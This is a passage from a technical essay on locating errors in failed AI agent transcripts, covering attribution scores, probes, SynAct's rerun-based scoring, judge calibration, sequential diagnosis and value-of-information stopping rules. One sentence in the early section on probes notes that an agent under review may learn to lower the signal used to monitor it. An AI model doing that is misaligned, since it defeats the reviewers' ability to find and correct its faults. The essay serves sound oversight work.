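where $s$ is everything so far, $a$ is the next piece of text and $\beta$ is a constant. The score is high if training made the model more inclined to write $a$ in that situation. To find an error, one looks for the step with the lowest score. On the retail tasks this predicted success with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.72, much better than confidence, but a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge reached 0.87 on average for the first three models and roughly tied on the fourth. On airline tasks the ratio did better than the judge for three of the four models. Oh and colleagues chose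 the way of combining word scores that worked best for each task, which flatters the results somewhat.

Reviewers can also use a model's internal state to estimate which steps are likely to be wrong. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of small open models as the models processed Who&When logs. When prompted, a model with 7 billion parameters named the right step in at most 14% of short logs, while a probe on the same model found it in 48%. However, the probe needs labelled failures for training, and both kinds of signal need access that most users of commercial models don't have. If the signal comes from the agent under review, the agent may also learn to lower it.

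### Does every failed run have one decisive step?

All these accuracies assume that each failure has one correct answer, but that answer depends on how correcting a step affects the later ones. In the earlier example, the run mislabelled a chart at step 30 and fatally misread prices at step 90. Step 90 is the decisive error only if correcting step 30 leaves the later steps unchanged. But the formal definition in Who&When adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting step 30 also repairs step 90, so the harmless chart label becomes the decisive error. The annotators presumably used common sense, since they had to pick the most serious mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues concede that severity can be subjective.

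The stricter reading also has a problem, because some runs have no decisive error and others have several. If the agent swaps the dates and also loads last year's prices, and either mistake alone would ruin the forecast, correcting one still leaves a failed run. A run can have several decisive errors if, for example, a later step could have caught the first mistake. Choosing the earliest gives a unique label but hides that correcting a later step would also have worked.

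Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, tested corrections by making them. A stronger model proposed five alternatives to each action in a failed run. Where a judge rated the original action poorly and an alternative well, they swapped in the alternative and let the original agent finish the task. They kept the steps where this led to success and used them for training, which needed supervision at only 16% of the steps. If that share is typical of a single run, a failed run of 25 steps would have about four steps where a different action could have led to success.

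One success after a swap doesn't prove much, however, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. A fairer measure compares two sets of reruns from the same point:

$$D(t) = P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ left as it was})$$

If the agent succeeds in eight of ten reruns with the correction and three of ten without it, $D(t)$ is about 0.5. A step can therefore be more or less decisive, which seems more accurate for an agent that behaves differently each time. An engineer can then treat a step named as decisive as a good place to start, and keep looking after finding a fault there.

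### SynAct: rerunning the task to find the choices that matter

Testing corrections requires someone to propose them. Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SYNACT*, get by without proposals by letting the agent disagree with itself. They run the same task eight times, look for points where different runs made different choices in the same situation, and ask whether those choices went with different final outcomes. The score of a decision is the mutual information between the action taken, $A$, and the outcome, $O$:

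$$I(A;O) = H(O) - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\, H(O \mid A = a)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, as in the first section, and $n_a$ is the number of runs that took action $a$. The score includes only actions that at least two runs took, and $N$ is the sum of $n_a$ over those actions. The score is how much learning which action the agent took would reduce uncertainty about the outcome.

In a hypothetical example, the forecasting agent runs eight times. Four runs forecast 1,000 units and four forecast 1,400. The runs use two different ways of removing duplicates in block 3, but both produce the same table. The runs also differ in how they choose the evaluation split in block 6.

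| Choice | Runs | Forecast 1,000 | Forecast 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3: match order numbers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Block 3: compare whole rows | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Block 6: split by date | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Block 6: split at random | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The outcomes divide evenly, so $H(O) = 1$ bit. Then:

- block 3: $1 - (\tfrac{4}{8} \times 1 + \tfrac{4}{8} \times 1) = 0$ bits
- block 6: $1 - (\tfrac{5}{8} \times 0.72 + \tfrac{3}{8} \times 0) = 0.55$ bits

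The reviewer should look at how the choices split. A rule based on disagreement alone would choose block 3, where the entropy of the choices themselves is 1 bit, compared with 0.95 bits in block 6.

The calculation doesn't use the right answer. If the true figure were 800 units, all eight runs would have failed, and a score based on success would be zero everywhere because success never varied. SynAct's score for the split would still be 0.55, because the two choices led to different wrong forecasts. The score can't show which choice was wrong, or whether both were, so a person still has to judge.

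Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the two extreme cases. If every run ends the same way whatever the agent chose, the score is exactly zero. If no outcome is shared between different actions, then with eight runs and a minimum of two per action the score is at least

$$H_2(2/8) = -\tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{3}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

where $H_2$ is the entropy of a two-way choice. Any threshold between 0 and 0.81 therefore separates these two kinds of decision, without relying on a large sample. The split in block 6 is neither kind, and most real decisions won't be either. In between, chance plays a part. With two actions and two outcomes that have no connection at all, eight runs give an average score of 0.12 bits, and about 16% of such decisions score 0.3 or more. With four possible outcomes the average rises to 0.35. For this reason Liu and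 colleagues use the score to rank decisions and don't treat a positive value as proof of anything.

The more serious limit is that the method can flag only steps where the runs differ. If the agent swaps day and month in all eight runs, block 2 scores zero. An action that the agent takes in a tenth of its runs has only a 19% chance of appearing at least twice in eight. The score also measures only association, so some hidden difference between the runs may explain both the action and the outcome.

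Reruns are harder to compare when transcripts are long. Runs are comparable only where they have reached the same situation, which in the experiments meant having taken exactly the same actions up to that point. That works for tasks limited to 10 or 20 steps, as these were, but eight reruns of a 300-step task would probably diverge early, leaving no later steps to compare. A reviewer could instead compare corresponding blocks, such as the one where each run chooses an evaluation split, but differences in earlier blocks would then confound the comparison. Rerunning also requires a copy of the environment if the agent sends emails or deletes files.

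### How well SynAct worked

Liu and colleagues tested SynAct on database queries, a crafting game, shell commands and retail customer service, with four open models on each. SynAct picked the highest-scoring decisions from a set of training tasks and sent them in one batch to an expert, who wrote a rule of two to four lines. On new tasks the agent first worked alone, and if it failed in the way the rule described, it got a second attempt with the rule in its instructions.

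Accuracy rose in all 16 settings, by 11.7 points on average. That average uses the best of ten rounds of rule-writing for each setting, chosen by test results. After one round, the gain was 8.3 points. The agent saw the rule only after a failed first attempt, so it couldn't lose a success, which makes the improvement in every setting less impressive. When Liu and colleagues gave two rival methods the same protection, those methods gained 4.6 and 5.0 points, compared with 8.2 for SynAct in the same 12 settings.

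For choosing what to review, the important comparison is with other ways of picking decisions. An early experiment covered eight settings and changed only the selection rule:

| How it picked decisions | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Information about the outcome (SynAct) | 12.5 points |
| At random | 8.2 points |
| Information about success | 6.9 points |
| Entropy of the actions | 6.8 points |

SynAct performed best in every setting, and picking the most variable decisions did worse than picking at random. But when Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in all 16 settings under their final procedure, the four ways of picking decisions produced statistically indistinguishable gains of 6.6 to 7.6 points. Their explanation is that one type of mistake often dominates a set of tasks, so almost any sample of decisions reveals it. The case for using the score to write general rules is therefore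 weak.

It may be stronger for a reviewer with a single run to correct. In another test, the expert corrected the highest-scoring decision on an individual task, and the agent then had three attempts. This beat ten attempts without an expert in 14 of 16 settings, by 11.6 points on average. A version that also used the learned rule beat selection by action entropy in 12 of 16 settings, though the rule gave it an extra advantage.

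Claude Opus 4.6 stood in for the human expert throughout. One batch contained 49 decisions in about 27,000 characters, which Liu and colleagues think a person could read in minutes. However, nobody has tested whether a person would write rules as good as Claude's.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A reviewer can't put a judge's "90% sure" or a SynAct score of 0.55 bits directly into Bayes' rule, because neither is a probability of a fault. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the steps that received 0.3 turned out to be faulty. To calibrate a judge's scores, a reviewer can run the judge on old transcripts whose faults are known and count how many steps at each score were faulty.

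If a tool only ranks the steps, the reviewer can count how often the fault was in first place, second place and so on. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report how often the decisive error was among SOAP's top one, three and five steps in Who&When, and subtraction gives the rest:

| Place in the ranking | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 48% | 34% |
| Second and third, each | 13% | 4% |
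| Fourth and fifth, each | 8% | 4% |
| All other steps together | 9% | 49% |

On a long log, the first suggested step is well worth checking. If it turns out to be correct, the probability of error for the second and third rises to only about 6% each, and half the original probability is still spread over about 47 steps outside the top five. The reviewer should then probably switch from the list to a state check that can clear many steps at once.

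For a judge that names a block, the record should show what it tends to name when the fault is somewhere else. Suppose a judge reads the forecast transcript and names block 8, the summary. On old transcripts it was right about half the time when the fault was in block 8, but it also often blamed the summary for faults in the blocks just before it:

| Block with the fault | Starting probability | Chance that the judge names block 8 | New probability |
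|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 together | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.208 |

Each new probability is the product of the two columns before it, divided by the total of those products, 0.24. Although the judge blamed block 8, its verdict mainly makes block 7 more suspect. This is downstream contamination again, and using the record of past errors corrects for it.

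Who&When contains only failed runs, so accuracies measured on it apply only when the reviewer knows that the run failed. If the reviewer doesn't know, the table needs a "no fault" row. For example, if the chance of any fault is 0.3, the reviewer multiplies every block's probability by 0.3 and gives the new row 0.7. The judge's record must then also include transcripts without faults, so that the reviewer can see how often the judge blames a block when nothing is wrong.

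With few labelled transcripts, it is safer to fit a single number than a whole table. If the judge gives block $i$ a score $s_i$, one can use

$$p_i = \frac{s_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j s_j^{1/T}}$$

and choose the $T$ that gives the highest probability to the true faults in the old transcripts. A $T$ above 1 flattens overconfident scores. With $T = 2$, scores of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The ranking stays the same, so this can't correct a judge that habitually blames late steps.

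Overconfidence that is equal for all blocks therefore does not change the order of step checks, but it can make the reviewer stop too soon. Suppose the reviewer ignores the judge's record and accepts its stated 90% confidence in its choice of block 8. The remaining uncertainty would then appear to be 0.7 bits, rather than the 2.0 bits implied by the table above. The reviewer may think the search is nearly over and send the summary back for correction without checking anything else.

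In this case the order changes too, because the judge's overconfidence is worst for late blocks. The reviewer opens block 8 before block 7, which adds an average of $0.500 - 0.208 = 0.29$ checks, or about a minute and a half. That hardly matters with eight blocks, but in a long transcript one bad command might produce 30 error messages, and a judge might rate every one of them above the command. At five minutes a check, the reviewer would spend two and a half hours on the messages before opening the step that caused them.

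## Choosing the next check by how much it is expected to reveal

Once every block has a probability, the reviewer can calculate which check to make next. In the engineer's case, the run has failed and the aim is to find the originating fault. Technicians who repair electronics have long faced the same problem when a circuit gives a wrong output. Every measurement takes time, and each reading changes where it makes sense to measure next. Their method, sequential diagnosis, needs little change to work on transcripts.

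### How sequential diagnosis works

The standard version comes from de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*. Their program repeats four stages until one explanation stands out:

1. List the candidates, which are the sets of faulty parts that would explain the failure.
2. For each possible measurement, predict the result under every candidate.
3. Take the measurement that leaves the lowest expected entropy.
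4. Update the candidates' probabilities with Bayes' rule and start again.

In their main example, three multipliers feed two adders. The first adder sums the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and the second sums those of multipliers 2 and 3. Each multiplier should give 6 and each adder 12, but the first adder gives 10. Multiplier 2 can't be the only faulty part, because its output goes into both sums and the second sum is right. The leading candidates are therefore the first adder and multiplier 1, at about 48% each. Measuring the output of multiplier 1 separates them, since a 4 would mean the multiplier is faulty and a 6 would point to the adder. Measuring multiplier 3 would reveal almost nothing, because its output should be 6 under either explanation. A reviewer can likewise look for an intermediate table that should be right under one explanation and wrong under another.

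De Kleer and Williams also found a shortcut for the third stage. Let $P(r)$ be the probability of result $r$, $P(U)$ the total probability of the candidates that make no prediction about the check, and $m$ the number of possible results. The expected entropy after the check is

$$H_{\text{after}} = H + \sum_r P(r)\log_2 P(r) + P(U)\log_2 m$$

If every candidate predicts a result, the last term is zero, and the information gain is simply the entropy of the result. For a check that fails with probability $q$,

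$$IG = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The best next check is the one whose result is hardest to predict, so the reviewer doesn't have to work out new probabilities for every possible outcome. Among pass-or-fail checks, this is the one whose chance of failing is closest to one half.

### The first two checks on the forecast

For a step check, the chance of failing is the block's own probability, and for a state check it is the total for all the blocks up to that point. For the sales forecast, this gives:

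| Check | Chance of failing | Information gain (bits) | Minutes | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step check on block 7 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 5 | 0.19 |
| Step check on block 6 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 5 | 0.14 |
| State check after block 4 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 20 | 0.04 |
| State check after block 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.05 |
| State check after block 7 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 20 | 0.02 |

The reviewer should start with the step check on block 7. It reveals nearly as much as the most informative check, the state check after block 6, and takes a quarter of the time.

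The estimate of one full bit for the state check is also optimistic, because a leaky evaluation split can look much like a sound one. If the check is no better than a coin toss when the fault is in block 6, then $P(U) = 0.20$, the chance of failing is $0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40$, and the gain drops to $0.97 - 0.20 = 0.77$ bits.

If block 7 proves clean, the reviewer updates the probabilities and compares the checks again:

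- state check after block 5: chance of failing 0.50, gain 1.00 bit
- step check on block 6: chance of failing 0.33, gain 0.92 bits
- state check after block 6: chance of failing 0.83, gain 0.65 bits

The best place for a state check has moved from after block 6 to after block 5. The step check on block 6 is still expected to reveal far more per minute than any state check, so it comes next.

Suppose the reviewer uses only step checks, in order of suspicion. The average number of checks needed to locate the fault is

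$$1(0.40) + 2(0.20) + 3(0.10) + 4(0.10) + 5(0.10) + 6(0.05) + 7(0.05) = 2.65$$

(The last term covers blocks 1 and 2 together, because a clean result on block 2 leaves only block 1.) The best plan with only state checks needs two checks if the fault is in block 6, 7 or 8, and up to six if it is in block 1 or 2. By coincidence, it also averages 2.65 checks, but the step checks take about 13 minutes and the state checks 53.

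State checks also find the faulty block by elimination, so the search can end before anyone has seen the fault. An engineer who wants to repair the agent will then want to open the block, which adds five minutes every time. With step checks, this extra check is necessary only when the fault is in block 1. In general, confirmation adds little work. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) proves that if the search must end by confirming the culprit directly, the best plan still needs, on average, less than one question more than the entropy. But that result allows any yes-or-no question, and a reviewer has only the two kinds of check.

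### Half-splitting

If $n$ blocks are equally likely to contain the fault, a state check after block $k$ fails with probability $k/n$. By the formula above, the check gives the most information, exactly 1 bit, when $k = n/2$, and either result rules out half the blocks. Repeating this locates the fault in about $\log_2 n$ checks. Engineers call this method half-splitting, and it is older than the entropy method.

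When some blocks are more likely than others to contain the error, the reviewer should check at the point that divides the probability in half. The middle of the forecast's transcript is after block 4, but there is an 80% chance that the error is in the later blocks, so the best place to check is after block 6. De Kleer and Williams show the same effect in a chain of four inverters, which are parts that flip a signal. If the output is wrong and the inverters are equally reliable, the best place to measure is halfway along the chain. If the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as each of the others, it is better to measure just after it. If nobody has checked the output yet, it is best to measure that first. A reviewer who doesn't know whether a run failed should therefore usually start with its final result.

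AI researchers use half-splitting to find the first wrong step in mathematical solutions. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a state check that needs no human. A model finishes the solution several times from the middle step, and if any attempt reaches the right answer, the search moves to the later half. The researchers used this method on about 553,000 incorrect solutions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) improves on it by starting where errors are likely to be, given the difficulty of the question. In its worked example, this takes two checks instead of three. (GPT-4o's binary search on Who&When, by contrast, had no such test and relied on the model's reading of each half.)

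Half-splitting assumes that there is only one fault, because the reviewer stops suspecting the later blocks after a failed state check. It also assumes that errors persist, because the reviewer stops suspecting the earlier blocks after a pass, which is safe only if an error made there would still be visible. One mistaken verdict sends the rest of the search into the wrong half.

### Fewest checks or least time

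Combining the two kinds of check can reduce the number needed. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) studies a game in which a player guesses a number drawn from a known distribution. The question "is it less than $c$?" works like a state check, and "is it $c$?" works like a step check. The best guarantee with only the first kind is an average of at most the distribution's entropy plus 2 questions, and adding the second kind lowers this to the entropy plus 1.

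A transcript of three blocks shows where the difference comes from. If the middle block is almost certainly the faulty one, little uncertainty remains, but proving it takes two state checks, one before the block and one after, whereas one step check is enough.

Dagan and colleagues achieve their guarantee by asking directly about the top suspect if its probability is above 0.3, and otherwise splitting the probability as evenly as possible. On the forecast, their rule starts with a step check on block 7 (0.40), then one on block 6 (0.33). If both are clean, the top suspects are blocks 4, 5 and 8 at 0.25 each, so the next move is a state check after block 4. This plan averages 2.55 checks, the fewest possible with yes-or-no questions of any kind. But it takes about 19 minutes, compared with 13 for step checks alone, because the rule ignores the difference between a 20-minute check and a 5-minute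 check.

Rodler, Schmid and Schekotihin (2017), in *Inexpensive Cost-Optimized Measurement Proposal for Sequential Model-Based Diagnosis*, point out that sequential diagnosis usually minimizes the number of measurements and ignores the cost of each one, which here is the reviewer's time. Their remedy is to treat all checks within a set tolerance of the most informative one as tied, and to choose the least costly. With a tolerance of 0.05 bits, this works for the first check on the forecast, where 0.97 bits ties with 1.00 and the reviewer chooses the five-minute check. It fails on the second, where 0.92 bits falls just outside the tolerance and the reviewer spends an extra 15 minutes to gain 0.08 bits. When the times differ this much, dividing the gain by the minutes is probably the better rule.

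### When state checks are worth the time

Step checks have the higher expected information per minute here because there are few blocks and one of them is highly suspect. In a transcript with 64 equally suspect blocks, the first step check would have a 1 in 64 chance of finding the fault. Its expected yield would be 0.12 bits, or 0.02 bits per minute, compared with 0.05 bits per minute for a state check in the middle.

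| Plan for 64 equally suspect blocks | Average checks | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Step checks only | 32.5 | 162 |
| State checks only | 6 | 120 |
| Two state checks, then step checks | 10.4 | 82 |

The third plan is the fastest because a step check becomes more informative as fewer suspect blocks remain. After two state checks, 16 blocks are left, and a step check on any of them gives 0.07 bits per minute. If the reviewer has to use one kind of check for the whole search, state checks become faster at a little over 40 equally suspect blocks.

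These figures assume that a state check takes 20 minutes anywhere in the transcript. That is doubtful in a long transcript, where the reviewer may have many more files to compare at block 48 than at block 8. If state checks took more than about 27 minutes on average, using only state checks would be slower than using only step checks. The best choice of check also depends on how evenly suspicion is spread across the blocks, as well as on the transcript's length. If a reliable judge put 40% of the probability on one of the 64 blocks, a step check on that block would be worth as much as it is in the forecast, and the reviewer should make it first.

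### When the probabilities are wrong

How well the entropy rule works depends on how accurate its probabilities are. In *Evaluating Active Learning Heuristics for Sequential Diagnosis*, Rodler and Schmid (2018) measured how much this matters by comparing eight rules for picking the next question, including random choice. They used four faulty knowledge bases (collections of logical statements that contradict one another), each with between 48 and 1,782 possible explanations. A simulated expert answered questions until only one explanation was left, and every question was treated as requiring the same effort.

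Rodler and Schmid varied how uneven the fault probabilities were and how well the expert's answers matched them. Suppose the probabilities implied a 70% chance of a "yes". When the probabilities were sound, the expert said yes 70% of the time. When they were uninformative, it said yes half the time, and when they were misleading, 30% of the time. There were 12 settings of each type. The table shows, for five of the rules, in how many settings the rule came within 3% of the fewest questions:

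| How the rule picks a question | Sound | Uninformative | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest information gain (the entropy rule) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Singles out the most probable explanation | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Likelier answer rules out the most explanations | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Splits the number of explanations in half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 8 |

No rule was best in every setting. The worst rule always required at least 30% more questions than the best one, and 277% more in the most extreme setting. Rodler and Schmid conclude that the popular entropy rule did well in only one set of scenarios, evidently those with sound probabilities.

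The results differ because the rules rely on the probabilities to different degrees. The entropy rule uses them for every choice, so it does better when they are sound and worse when they are misleading, and both effects grow as the probabilities become more uneven. Splitting the explanations by number ignores the probabilities, so it did about equally well whether they were sound or misleading, but it never came close to the best.

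The second rule in the table is in effect a step check on the top suspect, and it was among the best in half of the 36 settings. This supports opening the likeliest block first less than it appears to, because the expert's answers in the uninformative settings were coin tosses. A question that singled out one explanation among ten therefore got a "yes" about half the time, whereas a reviewer with useless probabilities who opened one of ten blocks would find the fault there only about a tenth of the time. With sound probabilities and equally reliable parts, the same rule sometimes did much worse than the others, as it would in the transcript with 64 equally suspect blocks.

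Misleading probabilities could more than double the review time. Suppose the true probabilities are roughly the reverse of those in the table: 0.40 for block 1, 0.20 for block 2, 0.10 each for blocks 3 to 5, 0.05 for block 8, 0.03 for block 6 and 0.02 for block 7. A reviewer who makes step checks in the original order would then need 5.8 checks on average instead of 2.65, or 29 minutes instead of 13. That is still less than the 53 minutes that state checks take when the probabilities are right. So for a short transcript, choosing the faster kind of check matters more than choosing the right order.

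If several leading suspects in a row turn out to be clean in a long transcript, the list of suspects may be wrong, and it makes sense for the reviewer to start splitting the transcript by position. One of the eight rules similarly adjusts how cautious it is based on how many explanations it has eliminated so far. Its results mostly fell between those of the entropy rule and splitting by number.

### More than one fault

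De Kleer and Williams allow for several faults by making each candidate a set of parts. If part $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the starting probability that exactly the parts in set $C$ are faulty is

$$P(C) = \prod_{i \in C} p_i \prod_{i \notin C} (1 - p_i)$$

Eight blocks have 255 possible sets of one or more faulty blocks, so in practice one keeps only the most probable.

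In De Kleer and Williams's circuit, multiplier 2 was giving 4 instead of 6 and the second adder was adding 2 too many, so the second sum came out right by accident. After multiplier 1 was measured at 6, the first adder had a 94% probability of being the only faulty part, and it took two more measurements to show that it wasn't faulty. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when a candidate reaches a probability of about 0.9, and raising the threshold if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. Someone who stopped at 0.9 here would have replaced a working part. Errors in a transcript can cancel in the same way, for example if the agent loses one week of orders and counts another week twice.

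Agent runs often contain more than one fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs, most of them from Who&When. In 26 of the runs, a second, causally independent fault contributed to the failure. In 8 more, the second fault was in the harness, the software that runs the agent. No person has checked the annotations systematically, so these counts are rough, but they are not surprising. If the reviewer has found one faulty block and each of the other seven has a 5% chance of a fault of its own, the chance of at least one more is $1 - 0.95^7 \approx 0.30$.

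The one-fault assumption does the most harm after the reviewer finds the first fault. It then sets the probability of a fault in every other block to zero, although the reviewer has learned only that one block is wrong. With state checks, the assumption does harm earlier, because an early fault that persists makes every later state check fail and so hides any later faults. Step checks avoid this problem because the reviewer judges each block on the inputs it received. A reviewer who has used half-splitting to find a fault in block 2 should therefore still make step checks on blocks 6 and 7 before sending the work back.

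When a trajectory has several faults, the engineer also needs to look for a set of steps rather than a single one. Rafi and colleagues define a decisive step set as the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough to produce the right result. In the earlier example, the swapped dates and the use of last year's prices together form such a set.

### Errors that the agent repairs

Half-splitting also assumes that errors persist, but agents often repair their own. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs, and three researchers checked every annotation. Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on computer-use tasks (in desktop and browser applications) and 32.8% on a separate set of web tasks. Even in runs that failed, they repaired 37.8% on average.

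Suppose the agent swaps the dates in block 2, notices and corrects them in block 5, and then ruins the forecast in block 7. A state check after block 6 passes and leads the reviewer to block 7. But a state check after block 4 fails, and further checks lead the reviewer back to block 2, where fixing the dates doesn't fix the forecast.

Half-splitting does find a real fault in this case. The reviewer always keeps a stretch of the transcript that begins in a correct state and ends in a wrong one, until only a single block remains. If the verdicts are correct, that block must have introduced an error. The search can't guarantee that the error lasted, so before blaming the block, the reviewer should follow the arrows on the map forward to see whether the error reached the final result.

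Dividing the transcript into blocks removes much of the problem, because most repairs are quick. The median time from error to repair was two steps on the computer-use tasks and three on the web tasks. If a block has ten steps, the agent will make and fix most of the errors it repairs within a single block, and a state check at the end of the block will pass. A few repairs took far longer, up to 78 steps.

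Some evidence suggests that errors persist much more reliably than this, but it leaves out errors that agents fully repaired. Wang and colleagues found 34 runs in which something responded to a problem, usually with a retry or a new plan, but the response never fully removed the error. They had defined the main fault in each run as the earliest one whose consequences reached the failure, so a fully repaired error couldn't count. In 11 of 88 Who&When runs, the step that people had marked as decisive came before the fault that Wang and colleagues identified. In most of these runs, the marked step was a real error that the agents repaired, and a different fault caused the failure.

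In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 78 failed banking runs in which the agent took a wrong action or omitted a required one. The first such mistake came a median of four required steps before the failure, and the agent then failed an average of 3.2 further checks against the list of required actions. Zhao and colleagues interpreted the later failures as consequences of the first, as half-splitting requires, although some may have been new mistakes. It seems reasonable to expect the fault that ruined a run to persist, but not to expect every error along the way to do so.

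### Faults that are not on the list

The calculation can't find a fault that is missing from the list of candidates. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, called this one of the real problems in diagnosis because programs could not diagnose parts that failed in unlisted ways. In agent runs, the fault may lie outside the agent's steps. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of the 58 Magentic-One failures in Who&When and found that 26 had ended when a content filter blocked a request to the model. In 25 of these, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the dataset's annotators had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, which directs the other agents.

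A reviewer can allow for this by adding a "something else" candidate, which covers omissions and harness failures. Suppose it starts at 5%, and the probabilities of the forecast's eight blocks shrink slightly to total 95%. If the five most suspect blocks all pass their step checks, "something else" rises to 34%, just ahead of block 3 at 33%. At that point the reviewer should look at how the run ended and compare the result with the task's requirements, as well as opening the remaining blocks.

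## Weighing a check against the decision it serves, and when to stop

The engineer in the last section knew the run had failed and wanted to find the fault. A reviewer who has to accept or reject the work doesn't know whether it contains a fault, and has little use for its exact location. *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (Chen, Renders and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case in phone support, where an automated helper asks a customer only enough questions to choose a remedy, even if several causes remain possible.

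### Counting the loss that a check prevents

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, trace the value of information to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. The first section gave the formula for a single check. For accepting and rejecting, it is easier to count losses, and what follows needs a version that covers a whole set of checks $B$. With $L(a)$ for the loss from action $a$ and $r$ for the combined results,

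$$VOI(B) = \min_a E[L(a)] - \sum_r P(r)\,\min_a E[L(a) \mid r]$$

This is the expected loss of deciding now, minus the expected loss of deciding after the checks.

Information gain has the same form, with entropy in place of the smallest expected loss, so it also counts results that leave the decision unchanged. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, work out when a measure of uncertainty matches the value of information for some decision-maker. Entropy does, but few reviewers face the decision it corresponds to, in which they must assign a probability to every block and lose more the less probability they gave the true one.

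### Three checks that are worth something only together

Suppose the forecast has a 0.2 chance of being faulty and that a faulty forecast has its fault in exactly one block, with the same probabilities as before. Accepting a faulty forecast costs 100, rejecting a sound one costs 10, and correct decisions cost nothing. The reviewer has only step checks, which never give a wrong verdict. With no checks at all:

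- accepting costs $0.2 \times 100 = 20$ on average
- rejecting costs $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ on average

The reviewer should therefore reject, although the forecast is probably sound.

Now let the checks cover blocks that hold a share $m$ of the fault probability. If a check finds the fault, the reviewer rejects the work and loses nothing. If every check comes back clean, the reviewer can accept the work and risk faults in the unchecked blocks, or reject it anyway. Averaged over all results, the loss is the smaller of $20(1-m)$ and $8$.

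- Block 7 alone ($m = 0.40$): the smaller of 12 and 8, so the loss stays at 8 and the check is worth nothing.
- Blocks 7 and 6 ($m = 0.60$): 8 either way, so still nothing.
- Blocks 7, 6 and 4 ($m = 0.70$): the smaller of 6 and 8, so the three checks together are worth 2.

The check on block 7 looks useful by information gain. It finds the fault with probability $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$, which gives 0.40 bits, more than any other step check.

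Checking block 7 has no value because the reviewer should reject the work whatever the result. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, derive the probability at which someone should switch between two actions. Here it is $10/(10+100)$, so the reviewer should accept only if the chance of a fault is below 9.1%. A clean block 7 lowers that chance from 20% to 13.0%, which is still too high. A clean block 6 lowers it to 9.1%, where accepting and rejecting are equally good, and a clean block 4 lowers it to 7.0%, where the reviewer should accept. Finding a fault doesn't change the decision, because the reviewer was already going to reject the work.

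If the chance of a fault were only 0.05, the reviewer would accept by default, and finding any fault would change the decision to reject. The check on block 7 would then be worth $0.05 \times 0.4 \times 100 = 2$ by itself. The value of a perfect check depends on combining it with other checks only if the reviewer would reject by default.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why this happens in general. With a limited number of actions, each one is best over a whole range of beliefs, and information that leaves the reviewer inside the same range is worthless. But Whitmeyer also proves that even a little information has value if it is the best kind for the decision. Suppose half of all sound sales forecasts, and no faulty ones, come close to the finance department's own estimate. Comparing the two numbers yields only 0.17 bits, but it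 lets the reviewer accept at once in 40% of cases, saving 10 each time, so it is worth 4 on average. A reviewer who is inclined to reject should look for a test like this, which only good work can pass.

### Why looking one check ahead stops too soon

Suppose each step check adds 0.5 to the loss. A greedy value-of-information rule compares this with the value of each check on its own, which is 0, so it stops at once and rejects the forecast, for an expected loss of 8. Heckerman and colleagues point out that such a rule contradicts its own assumption, because it values each check as if it were the last but then allows another.

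A better rule compares the cost of further checks with the value of the best remaining set. With $C(B)$ for the expected cost of a set, the reviewer continues as long as

$$\max_B \,[\,VOI(B) - C(B)\,] > 0$$

and otherwise makes the decision that now has the smaller expected loss. Eight blocks have 255 possible sets, but there is no need to try them all. Heckerman and colleagues sort the checks by their individual net values, then value the first one, the first two, the first three and so on. If any of these groups is worth its cost, the first check goes ahead and the calculation starts again. In the forecast all eight checks tie at −0.5, so the reviewer should sort them by fault probability instead.

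The expected cost is a little less than 0.5 per check, because the reviewer stops on finding a fault. The second check, for instance, is necessary only 92% of the time and costs 0.46 on average. For the forecast, this gives:

| Next block to check | Share covered | Expected loss from the decision | Value so far | Expected cost so far | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 |
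| 6 | 0.60 | 8.0 | 0 | 0.960 | −0.960 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.400 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.830 | 2.170 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.250 | 3.750 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.660 | 4.340 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 3.065 | 4.535 |
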